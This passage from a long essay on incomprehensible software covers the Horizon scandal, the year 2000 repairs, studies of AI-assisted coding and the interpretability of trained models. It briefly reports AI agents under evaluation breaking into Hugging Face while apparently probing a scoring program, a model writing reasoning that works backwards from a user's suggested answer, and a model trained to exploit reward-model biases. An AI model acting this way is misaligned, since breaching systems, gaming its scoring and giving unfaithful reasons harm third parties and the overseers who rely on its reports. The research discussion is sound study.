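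A change in the law made their position worse. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required a party who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, thought the rule impractical and assumed that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or come from mistakes in the data entered. Parliament repealed the section with effect from April 2000, while the Post Office was installing Horizon. Courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise.

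A defendant could rebut the presumption by producing some evidence of a fault, and the prosecution then had to prove that the machine was reliable. But the error log belonged to Fujitsu, and a subpostmaster could see only her own screen and printouts. The Law Commission's assumption also failed, because a duplicated transaction looked to an investigator like missing money rather than a computer error, and the Post Office already suspected the subpostmaster. The European Union's later presumption against companies that withhold evidence would put the burden on the party that has the records, but it applies to compensation claims, not prosecutions.

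In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It held that the Post Office's failures of investigation and disclosure were so serious that the prosecutions were an affront to justice. In May 2024 Parliament passed an Act quashing convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland as a group, and the Scottish Parliament passed a similar Act soon after.

In July 2025, Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry, published the first volume of his report, which covers the harm to the victims and compensation. He found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of what happened to them. He also found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original Horizon could produce errors, while the organisation kept up the fiction that Horizon's data were always accurate.

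The 555 claimants settled for £57.75 million in 2019, and their legal and funding costs took most of it. The government later set up further compensation schemes, and by June 2025 it put total payments at more than £1 billion, to over 7,300 people. By then, no one at the Post Office or Fujitsu had faced trial. The police had identified seven suspects and said they would study the inquiry's final report before sending files to prosecutors. The Ministry of Justice had gone no further on the presumption about computers than asking for evidence, between January and April 2025, on how criminal courts should treat material that software produces.

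Fujitsu's engineers could explain many of Horizon's faults, sometimes quickly, so it was not a system that nobody understood, at least in Weizenbaum's sense. There may have been shortfalls that nobody could have explained. The Callendar Square fault went on for years, partly because it lay in another company's code, and the judge had to choose between experts who disagreed about how many faults there were. But people in the organisations knew enough that they should have stopped telling courts the figures could be trusted.

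Fujitsu replaced large parts of the system and the later versions were better, so it was not immune to change either. Weizenbaum's third claim, that responsibility would disappear because nobody could understand the program, fits very well in one respect. For about twenty years, nobody who built or ran Horizon answered for its errors. But the Post Office shifted responsibility to the subpostmasters, who had the least chance of understanding the program, by withholding what others knew.

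### The year 2000 repairs

The strongest evidence against the claim that old programs cannot be changed comes from the late 1990s. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, such as 95 for 1995. A program calculating interest on a 1995 loan would subtract 95 from the current two-digit year, getting 4 in 1999 but −95 in 2000.

Programmers had two main remedies. They could widen every stored year to four digits, which meant altering the data and every program that read them. Or they could add a rule, known as windowing, that treated, for example, 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029 and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999. The loan calculation is then correct, because 2000 − 1995 is 5. But this rule would treat a birth year of 1925 as 2025, and it will fail for everybody in 2030, which it will treat as 1930. Like the rule that saved Teitelman's missionaries, it depends on an unstated assumption.

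Estimates of the cost of year 2000 repairs are rough. The consultancy Gartner expected the world to spend between $300 billion and $600 billion, and the US Department of Commerce put the American share at around $100 billion. The federal government spent about $8.5 billion, and by the end of 1999 it reported that nearly all of its more than 6,000 critical systems were ready. Power, telephone, banking and air traffic systems kept working when the date changed.

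One of the worst failures happened in Sheffield, where a hospital computer began in January 2000 to miscalculate the ages of pregnant women, and therefore their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The wrong results looked like ordinary ones, and about 150 women received them before staff discovered the fault in May.

Sceptics, among them the economist John Quiggin, have argued that much of the spending was unnecessary, because countries that did far less also had few serious problems. Even if they are right, programmers altered a vast amount of old code, much of it written by people who had left, and the altered programs still worked. If Weizenbaum had been right that a substantial modification would very likely make such a system inoperable, the repairs themselves should have caused the disaster.

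One could reply that these changes were widespread but required little understanding of the programs. A programmer could correct the date in a calculation without knowing why the bank charged certain customers more. She did have to find the places where the program used dates, and some organisations struggled even with that because they had lost the source text of programs they were still running. She also had an independent standard for the right answer, which the owners of a patchwork usually lack. Everyone agrees on the calendar, and a team could set a test computer's clock forward to January 2000 and see what happened. The repairs therefore refute the claim for changes that have a clear purpose and a clear test, but they are much weaker evidence about changes to the rules by which a program decides who gets a loan.

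Accountability was also unusually clear. No manager could move the deadline, and directors and ministers knew they would take the blame for a failure. Organisations that had postponed maintenance for decades found the money and the programmers within a few years. Some of the apparent immunity to change in the GAO's reports may therefore be a lack of urgency.

### The July 2026 incident

A recent case is relevant to how long it can take to explain what a system did. From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, seven days after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). On 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended, OpenAI and two outside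 organisations, METR and Redwood, published reports on it. METR judged that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

The dates match Wiener's worry that understanding would arrive too late to be of use. They don't prove that the agents were incomprehensible, since the discovery may have come late only because nobody was watching. Nor do they show whether a longer investigation could explain why the agents acted as they did.

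### The trouble with well-documented cases

These cases are not a random sample, so they can't show how often large programs become incomprehensible or whether the proportion is rising. Weizenbaum chose the balloons because the accident was striking, and the GAO looks for the systems in the worst condition. Horizon became a national scandal only after hundreds of claimants had found the money for a long lawsuit. The cases can show what is possible, such as repairing old code on a huge scale, or convicting people on evidence from a program whose makers had logged its faults.

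The selection of cases also biases the evidence against Weizenbaum, because a failure can be described in detail only if somebody eventually explained it. If a program wrongly refuses people a benefit and no one works out why, there may be no judgment or audit to read, and perhaps no suspicion of an error. The military systems he feared most are still largely secret. The finding that people understood these systems better than he expected is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Horizon still shows that an institution can avoid answering for a program its engineers understand, regardless of how common such cases are.

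## Experiments and field studies on programmers' understanding of code

Weizenbaum assumed that programmers who inherit a program's text do not inherit its authors' understanding. Peter Naur, who had co-edited the record of the Garmisch conference, later offered a possible explanation in *Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985). He argued that a programming team's most important product is its members' understanding, and that the program itself is secondary. He called this understanding a theory, using the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense of the word. Someone who has a theory of an activity can carry it out and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

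A programmer who has what Naur called the "theory" of a payroll program can say what each part does for the firm, why it is written that way, and how best to add a new kind of bonus. To add the bonus well, she has to notice that it resembles something the program already handles. Naur thought nobody could write rules for such judgements, just as nobody can write down what makes two faces alike. He concluded that documentation could never contain the whole theory.

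Weizenbaum used "theory" to mean a theory of a program's subject, such as the integral calculus, which anyone could learn from a textbook. Naur used it to mean knowledge of how one particular program deals with its subject, which people get by working on that program. Knowing calculus did not help MACSYMA's users find a faulty line, because they did not know the program in Naur's sense. The builders of a patchwork may know it very well in that sense, even though no theory of its subject exists, and the organisation loses this knowledge when they leave. Naur thus gave a reason for a step that Weizenbaum had only asserted. He also answered the objection that the builders could have written everything down.

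His main example was a compiler. Group A had written it, and group B had to extend it to a slightly larger programming language on a different computer. B received the annotated program text, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice from A. In several major cases, B proposed patches that would have destroyed the compiler's power and simplicity, although the documentation discussed at length the existing facilities that made the patches unnecessary. Members of A spotted this instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over B's compiler without A's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

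Naur's other example was a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The producer's fault-finders had worked on it since the design stage, and they relied almost entirely on the annotated program text and what they already knew. Programmers at the customers' sites had the documentation and full guidance but regularly ran into problems that the fault-finders could easily solve.

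Naur held that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if the program keeps running and giving useful results. The death shows only when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. Naur called it "strictly impossible" to revive a program from its documentation alone, and thought a new team should usually throw the text away and start again. But he also wrote that revival is costly and may lead to a theory that differs from the original, which implies that a new team can build some theory of an old text. This weaker claim fits better with the newcomers who took over abandoned open-source projects, the year 2000 repairs, and the people who spoiled the compiler's design but were still able to modify it.

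### Learning with an assistant

Weizenbaum also thought that people come to understand a problem by programming it. In a passage from *Computer Power and Human Reason* that his grandchild Natalie quotes in a blog post, he writes that people program "in order to come to understand". He calls programming "a test of understanding" because a computer cannot execute a vague step that might pass in an essay. If he and Naur were right, a programmer who lets an AI system write the code will have less of the theory from the start, even before anyone leaves the team.

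Many programmers now work with code written by AI. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its programs in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This is the company's own count, and a person may still have made the main decisions about that code.

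Anthropic also supported one of the best-known experiments on what programmers lose by using AI. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. The participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio and were told to work as fast as they could. A random half could use a chat assistant that saw their code and could write the full solution. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

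The group with the assistant scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27. That is about 15 per cent of the total, although the paper gives 17 per cent and Anthropic's summary gives average scores of 50 and 67 per cent. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary. If the assistant had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance in about one in a hundred experiments. With 26 people in each group, the true size of the difference is uncertain, and a rough calculation from the published figures gives a range of 1 to 7 points.

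The assistant did not save a significant amount of time, though everyone who had it finished both tasks and four people without it did not. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding faults, the skill people most need to check code written by AI. Participants without the assistant ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone, which probably helped them learn this skill.

Quiz scores also varied with how people used the assistant. Four participants who had it write everything averaged 39 per cent, and four who repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code averaged 24 per cent. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65 per cent, about the same as the people without AI. These groups are tiny and their members chose their own methods, so the more curious or capable participants may have asked better questions.

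Studies of longer courses have not found the same harm. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of programming exams with 1,069 participants. When students could not use AI in the exam, those who had learned with it scored 0.06 standard deviations lower, with a 95 per cent range from 0.36 lower to 0.24 higher, so there is no clear sign that they had learned either more or less. When they could use AI in the exam, they scored 0.76 standard deviations higher.

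The two findings are compatible. Shen and Tamkin told people to hurry and tested them immediately, whereas a student who lets AI do an exercise can still learn the material from a lecture or while revising. The experiment is good evidence that people learn less from a task when AI does it for them, but much weaker evidence that they will know less a year later.

Observational data are mixed too. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. A style of practice that the study linked to AI was associated with slower skill growth among most users, but not among those who had been on teams for the leading student contests. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that the general question remains open because experiments can measure learning only in small groups, and companies' usage records,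 which cover far more people, do not show what they learned.

### Knowing one's own program

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested whether programmers understand the programs they produce, which was Naur's concern. The 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers who thought the study was about code quality and efficiency. Each participant solved one small Java task by hand and another with a chat assistant, and only read the description of a third. The experimenters then planted errors in both programs and in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked the participant to find them.

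| | Written by hand | Written with AI | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to write the program | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | – |
| Time spent looking for errors | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Estimated time per error found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |

The estimates in the last row come from a statistical model that allows for differences between participants and tasks. Participants took about 22 per cent less time to find an error in code they had written by hand than in code they had produced with AI. The plausible range is 1 to 38 per cent, so the experiment only just detected a difference. Memory seems to explain part of the difference. Participants said they had recognised 59 per cent of the errors they found in their hand-written code because they remembered the original, compared with 34 per cent in the AI-assisted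 code.

On these figures, the assistant saved about ten minutes of writing and added half a minute of searching, so a programmer would have to go back to the code about twenty times before the extra searching used up the time saved. But each task needed only a single short method (a named piece of a program), and three participants who had noticed little or no difference expected a larger one in larger programs. People also missed more of the errors when they had used the assistant.

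The biggest difference in understanding was between code that participants had helped to produce, with or without AI, and code they had never seen. At least for such small programs, inheriting a stranger's code reduces understanding much more than having AI help with one's own. This supports Weizenbaum's and Naur's concerns about the departure of programmers more than it supports fears about AI. However, participants who relied heavily on the assistant and engaged little with the task understood their code significantly less well, so a programmer who hands over more of the work may end up closer to the position of a stranger.

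Ten participants admitted checking the AI's code only superficially. One explained, "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self." Participants' impressions were not always reliable. Another said that human-written code was easier to understand and gave the unfamiliar program as an example, but AI had written that program too.

Two other experiments found larger losses. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students wrote C programs with ChatGPT and 26 without it. Right afterwards, 85 per cent of the students who had worked without ChatGPT could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48 per cent of the ChatGPT group. At a later test, 41 per cent of the ChatGPT group could not recall any line, compared with 4 per cent of the others. Recalling a line is a rather poor test of whether someone has a theory of the program in Naur's sense,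 because a programmer can forget the wording and still know what the program does and why.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) used a better test. It studied coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files and run programs on their own. Participants who used agents did the first task faster and more accurately than the others, but this advantage disappeared when everyone had to extend their own program without an agent. Being able to extend a program is close to what Naur meant by having its theory. The agent users also did worse on most kinds of question about the code they had just produced.

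Results from smaller trials differ on the size of the effect. Oertel and colleagues cite one with 21 participants that found no major difference in understanding between people who worked with AI and those who worked without it. In another, with 15 participants, GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, improved performance on an existing program without improving understanding of it. The participants who checked their work often understood it better. Trials this small could easily miss a moderate loss of understanding.

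### Maintaining someone else's AI-assisted code

A program that its own author barely understands might still be easy for someone else to work on. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, examined this with 151 participants, 95 per cent of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application with or without an AI assistant. In the second, the experimenters randomly assigned these programs to new participants to develop further without AI.

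The new developers took about as long and produced code of similar quality whether or not the original developers had used the assistant. Borg and colleagues found no significant difference, and their analysis suggests that any benefit from the assistant was small at most. The assistant had cut the median time for the first phase by about 31 per cent, without obviously making the code harder for the new developers to work on.

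The result from Borg and colleagues qualifies the other experiments but does not contradict them. Borg and colleagues tested people who had never seen the code, whereas Oertel and colleagues tested people on code they had produced themselves. Together, the results suggest that the assistant left the text about as clear as before but left its author knowing less about it. Naur would have expected something like this, since he thought the theory of a program was in its programmers and not in its text. In practice, a colleague with a question would get less help from the author.

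Borg and colleagues ran their study in late 2024, before coding agents became common. An assistant that completes a line or answers a question leaves most of the design to the programmer, but an agent can make hundreds of design decisions before anyone looks at the result. It is therefore risky to assume that the 2024 finding still applies.

### Cognitive debt

Programmers have begun to call this missing understanding "cognitive debt", after "technical debt", the work of tidying up code that a team released in haste. With cognitive debt, the team saves time now but must spend it later, when somebody needs to understand the code.

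*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) defines cognitive debt as the gap between what a person or team understands and what they need to understand for their present or future work. Like Rosenberg's definition of incomprehensibility, this one depends on what people want to do with a system. A team that will never change a program again needs to know very little about it, however complicated it is.

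Storey's *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) treats the loss of understanding as a problem of the whole team, whose members gradually lose their shared knowledge of a system. She points out that software development has never required any one person to understand an entire system. The team only needs to know enough collectively to change it safely, coordinate their work and be accountable for it. But if each programmer now understands less of their own part, the team collectively understands less, even if nobody leaves.

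The evidence that this is happening in companies comes mostly from self-reports. According to Oertel and colleagues, practitioners say that maintenance and debugging have become harder and that knowledge in their teams has become fragmented. They also describe a debt that can build up unnoticed when developers accept AI-generated solutions without trying to understand them. In one focus group, 22 participants saw the danger as an organisation accepting responsibility for parts of a system it does not fully understand, which is very close to what Weizenbaum feared. In an earlier survey with interviews, *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024), many developers liked learning faster with AI but worried about gaps in their knowledge and relying too much on AI. Such accounts show that the problem is familiar to programmers, but they give little idea of how common it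 is, because people who have had trouble are more likely to talk about it.

### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed field study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), analysed 196,212 pull requests and the records of 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests are proposed changes to the shared code, which a colleague usually reviews before they are included. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that its engineers should use AI to double their output within a year, which he measured in pull requests.

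The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when the company attributed about 90 per cent of all pull requests to AI. Some of the increase had other causes. The researchers compared developers who had taken up AI with colleagues whose use of it did not change in the same months, and estimated that AI had multiplied output by about 1.46. Even this figure is uncertain, because nobody had assigned the tools at random.

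The share of pull requests that later undid an earlier change stayed about the same, and the share accepted into the shared code fell from 91 to 85 per cent, which the researchers regard as essentially flat. They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is weak evidence about understanding, because a team may not understand code that works well. Naur's dead programs also ran well until somebody wanted to change them, and the company had been producing most of its code this way for only a few months.

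Reviewing changed much more. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 there were about 310 in April 2026, so the number that no human reviewed rose from roughly 11 to 99. The number with a written human comment also rose, from about 39 to 65, so people were doing more careful reviewing than before but could not keep up with the increase in pull requests.

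This matters because reviewers learn their colleagues' code as well as catching mistakes. Naur thought that new programmers could acquire a program's theory only by working closely with people who had it, and review is one of the main opportunities to do so. The loss of this knowledge would be hard to detect from the company's records, because a truck factor computed from them would be based on the assumption that developers knew the code AI had written under their names.

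*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people made with AI in open-source projects were closed without explicit review. Two thirds came from contributors who did not own the code they were changing, and these got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. Careful review of AI-generated code also takes more work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds with AI-generated code than with code written by people.

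### Using AI to understand old code

Programmers may never have to make up much of this missing understanding themselves, because AI can also explain code, test it and rewrite it. They already use AI this way. Borg and colleagues mention a survey of 669 users of IBM's coding assistant, who used it mainly to understand code and less to generate it. They generally felt that it made their work slightly faster and easier, but about 43 per cent thought it made them less effective.

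Some evidence suggests that explanations help people who ask for them. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, two participants had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result. They averaged 86 per cent on the quiz, the highest of any pattern of use, but two people are too few to show much. *AI Cosmos* (2026) randomly assigned 54 learners to a plain assistant, an assistant acting as a teacher, or a system designed for teaching, with a place to run and debug code. The last group improved the most. The study had no group without AI, so it shows only that the design of the tool affects how much people learn.

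Testing and rewriting are difficult because the code alone may not show what the program ought to do. If an AI system writes its tests by reading the program, the tests will confirm only that the program does what it already does, not that it does what the bank wanted. Translating an old program into a modern language is safer, because programmers can run both versions on the same data and compare the results. But a faithful translation will also reproduce the rule that customers with code 7 skip the credit check, and nobody will know why the rule is there.

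Data from the company whose output doubled offer a rough test of how much AI helps with old code. Developers who adopted AI submitted 44 per cent more pull requests in repositories (collections of code) created since 2022, but only 12 per cent more in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, which may explain some of the gap. Still, the benefit was smallest in the kind of code Weizenbaum worried about, even though the company put no limit on its developers' AI spending.

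Naur would probably have denied that a machine could have the theory of a program, because he thought only someone who knows the world can see how a new demand resembles an old one. But he described the theory by what its owner can do, so people can test an AI system for it by asking it to explain a program, justify its parts and propose good changes. An AI system that has only the text and the documentation is in the position of group B, whose patches would have worked but ruined the compiler. It took members of group A to notice this, so an organisation can best run such a test while it still employs people who know the program well enough to judge the answers.

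## How far the warning fits trained AI models

Naur thought that a program died when the people who understood how it worked and why it was built that way left. A trained model never had such people, because nobody wrote its weights. Philosophers and computer scientists call a system opaque when the people concerned cannot follow why it produced an output. By that definition, trained models and Weizenbaum's patchwork programs are both opaque, but for different reasons.

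| | Patchwork program | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the opacity | Many interacting patches by people who have mostly left | Automatic adjustment of a very large number of weights |
| Single parts | Any programmer who knows the language can read a line | A weight means nothing by itself, though researchers can label some patterns of activity |
| Author | Many programmers, each of whom wrote some of the lines | People chose the data, the design and the training goal, but nobody wrote the weights |
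| Theory of the subject behind it | None | None |
| Way of changing it | Programmers add or rewrite lines | Engineers train it further or replace it |
| Grounds for trust | Experience with the program in use | Tests before release, then experience |

### Parts that nobody wrote

A programmer can at least read any single line of a patchwork program, but nobody could tell her what a single weight in a trained model, such as 0.137, is for.

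Larger parts of a model are not much easier to read. A language model produces text one word or piece of a word at a time by passing the text so far through layers that contain simple units called neurons. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) explains that a neuron typically has several unrelated functions. This seems to be partly because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. Two neurons, for example, can represent three concepts if only one concept occurs at a time. The first neuron is active for one concept, the second for another, and both for the third. Someone who sees that the first neuron is active still has to check the second to know which concept is present, and a real model spreads its concepts over far more than two neurons.

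Weizenbaum exaggerated when he wrote that the Pentagon's systems had no authors, but a model's weights literally have no author. People still decide what data to use, which outputs to reward and whether to release the model, so the lack of an author for the weights does not by itself create a responsibility gap.

A model's history is also less helpful than a program's. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that people understand neither what a model has learned nor how it learned it. The paper compares training with complex systems in nature, which depend sensitively on their starting conditions, feed back on themselves, and respond differently in different contexts. Engineers usually start training from random weights, and each adjustment changes the model that the next one adjusts. They can record every adjustment, as the telephone programmers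 recorded every change to their switch. But the programmers also recorded why they made each change, while the only reason an engineer could give for an adjustment is that it was calculated to make the output fit the data a little better.

The 2024 article *On the opacity of deep neural networks* distinguishes inference-opacity from training-opacity and accepts that in one sense such networks are not opaque at all. Anyone with the weights can follow every multiplication that leads to an answer. But this would do little to help them understand the network, just as following a payroll program through each of the machine's elementary operations would do little to help them understand the program.

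The two kinds of system are most alike in their lack of a theory. Engineers understand the mathematics of the training procedure, but they cannot use it to determine whether a particular answer about medicine or law is right. People can still check some answers, because a subject may have a theory even if the model was not built on it. A user who asks a language model for an integral can differentiate the answer, as MACSYMA's users could. She would have no such check on advice from either kind of system about whether to grant a loan.

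### Secrecy, lack of training and learned systems

In 2016, Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity. *Data over dialogue* (2025), which applies her distinctions to medicine, calls them intentional concealment, technical illiteracy and cognitive mismatch. Under intentional concealment, a company or government keeps its system's workings secret, and people sometimes call the system incomprehensible when its owner has only refused to explain it. Technical illiteracy means that the people concerned lack the training to follow the workings. Cognitive mismatch comes from machine learning itself, which optimises mathematically over very many variables in a way that does not suit what Burrell called "the demands of human-scale reasoning".

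*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adopts Burrell's point that different kinds of opacity need different remedies. A court can order a company to disclose its records, which would have helped Horizon's subpostmasters. An expert can explain a program to jurors who cannot read code. Neither remedy is enough if engineers with all the records and the necessary expertise still cannot follow the system.

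Of Burrell's three kinds of opacity, cognitive mismatch comes closest to describing Weizenbaum's incomprehensible programs, because they had outgrown what a person can keep in mind. It fits only partly, since those programs grew through accumulated patches, whereas Burrell was describing the results of mathematical optimisation. The other two kinds, secrecy and lack of training, don't explain the programmers' difficulty, because they had the code and knew how to read it, though secrecy certainly kept the public from knowing about the military systems.

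*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) draws on Burrell to distinguish two kinds of opacity. A system is opaque in practice when particular people lack the capacity to examine it, and opaque in principle when there may be no user or developer who could understand it. The old patchwork programs were opaque only in practice, since a large enough team with enough years could presumably have worked them out. The paper holds that virtually all models trained on large data sets are opaque in both ways in their core aspects. "In principle" may be too strong, since researchers have begun to explain some of what happens inside these models.

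*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) is more sceptical of the excuse that nobody could understand the system. Organisations choose whether to use an opaque model, and the paper argues that an explainable one often performs nearly as well. Even when they choose an opaque model, they can usually disclose its objectives or training data. The paper warns that opacity can help decision-makers avoid accountability, so nobody should take their claims about it at face value. Wiener's gadget worshiper similarly hid behind a device he could not fully understand. The argument is convincing for something like a credit score, which a simple formula might calculate almost as well, but less so for a general-purpose language model, which no simple formula can replace.

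### An old condition or a new one

Matt Welsh wrote in January 2023 that nobody understands how large AI models work. W. B. Langdon replied that no person or team understands existing large computer systems either, in an exchange with Welsh that *Communications of the ACM* published that year as "The End Is Not Clear". Langdon argued that, because of staff turnover and other practicalities, neither the people who maintain such a system nor those who wrote it, if they are still a team at all, fully understand it. He added that these systems can exceed a billion lines of code and that people all over the world use them and benefit from them every day. He thus agreed with Weizenbaum about the facts but was much less worried by them.

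Welsh answered that people can inspect the source code of ordinary software, by hand or with automated tools, and understand it. A large AI model is just a collection of numbers. He compared studying one to trying to figure out how the brain works by looking at its connections under an electron microscope.

Welsh was right about single lines, but he did not show that anyone could understand a billion of them together. Reading one line a second without stopping would take nearly 32 years. Langdon did not consider what happens when somebody has to find a fault. Horizon's engineers could trace the repeated delivery at Dalmellington to a screen that had failed to clear and correct that code, but an engineer whose model gives a wrong answer has no comparable line to find.

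*Deep opacity and AI* (2025) agrees with Welsh. It describes an opacity that affects experts as well as users, and calls this specific to machine learning. The history of software contradicts that last claim, since Perl's core had become almost unmaintainable even for the experts in charge of it. Trained models differ from earlier programs in that experts cannot read the individual parts either, though researchers are now trying to change that.

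### Tracing one answer through a model

Interpretability research tries to explain a trained model's behaviour from its internal workings. In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on a method that produces attribution graphs, diagrams of the steps between a prompt (the text a user gives the model) and one word of the answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. In the second paper, Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model.

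One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model correctly answered "Austin". It might have got there by way of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence from its training data. The researchers investigated as follows:

1. They trained a replacement for the model's neurons, made of units called features. Each feature is active only rarely, and often for a concept that people can recognise, such as Texas. The replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.
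2. They ran the prompt and added a correction wherever the replacement differed from the original model. Nobody can interpret these corrections, but they indicate how much the explanation leaves out. The researchers also copied the original model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves from one word to another.
3. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to later ones, by multiplying its activity by the strength of the connection. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activity of 4 and a connection of strength 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, and a "capital" feature has an activity of 3 and a connection of strength 1. Together they contribute 4 × 0.5 + 3 × 1 = 5.
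4. They removed the features and connections that had little influence on the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the items in the graph and sacrifices about 20 per cent of the behaviour it explains.
5. They looked at texts in which each remaining feature was active, gave it a label, and grouped similar features by hand.
6. They went back to the original model and suppressed or exchanged groups of features, to see whether the answer changed as the graph predicted.

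The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. It also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model was also using a shortcut. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it completed the sentence with something that was not a capital. They then replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento", which it probably would not have done if it had only memorised a sentence about Dallas.

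This is close to Buchanan's 1976 proposal that a program should be able to display its line of reasoning. But he expected programmers to build the display into the program, whereas here people have to reconstruct the reasoning afterwards from an imitation of the model.

Attempts to trace how a trained model produces its output often fail. Lindsey and colleagues found that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, which they called a biased sample, and warned that even these covered only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. When they studied the model's poems, they found features for planned rhyme words about half the time. In the remaining cases, they could not tell whether the model had written the rhyme without planning it or their tools had missed the features.

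The replacement is also a rough copy. Ameisen and colleagues tested it without the corrections in a smaller model, using prompts where the original predicted the next word correctly but not very confidently. The best replacement chose the same word half the time. With the corrections, it matches the original exactly on the prompt under study, but it may still compute the answer differently. Because the researchers copy the attention patterns, the graph can show what information moved from one word to another but not why it moved. Even after step 4, a graph often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections, so the path from Dallas to Austin is a simplification.

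Some of the confirmation is less independent than it looks, because Lindsey and colleagues' way of suppressing features guarantees that certain nearby effects will agree with the graph. They therefore gave most weight to changes in the model's answer, such as from Austin to Sacramento.

### Written reasons and hidden habits

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and readers may take these for the model's reasons. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. In the prompt, a user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, but the graph indicated that it had worked backwards, dividing the suggested 4 by 5. When the researchers suggested other answers, the written steps consistently led to those instead. In September 2026 OpenAI said that the written reasoning of its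 newest model had become harder to monitor. Methods that examine a model's internals are more important if people cannot rely on what it writes.

Lindsey and colleagues also studied a model deliberately trained to exploit known biases in the programs that score answers during training. One bias was a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The researchers found a feature for the biases that was active in all 100 short prompts laid out as a conversation, but in only one of the 100 without that layout. In one poem, suppressing the related features cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48 to 12 per cent.

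Another bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient for a soup, the model answered "Chocolate", mostly through connections that bypassed the features for the biases. It had evidently learned a separate habit as well as a general strategy. The habit resembles a special case in a patchwork program, except that no programmer added it. The researchers already knew what the model had learned, so these results do not show that they could discover a goal nobody suspected.

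### Words inside the model

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the concepts that a model is in a position to mention, whether or not it does. At each layer, the model's state is a long list of numbers. The researchers calculated how a tiny change in this list would change the final layer, for the current word and all later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts. Leaving out two rescaling steps, they could then score every word in the model's vocabulary:

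word scores = U × J × h

Here h is the state at the layer under study, J is the average effect of that layer on the final one, and U is the fixed table the model uses to turn its final state into words. The highest-scoring words form a short list that people can read. The averaging is meant to pick out what a state generally disposes the model to say, rather than what it happens to say in one context. The researchers called the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical term for a table of such effects, and they called the set of patterns it finds the J-space.

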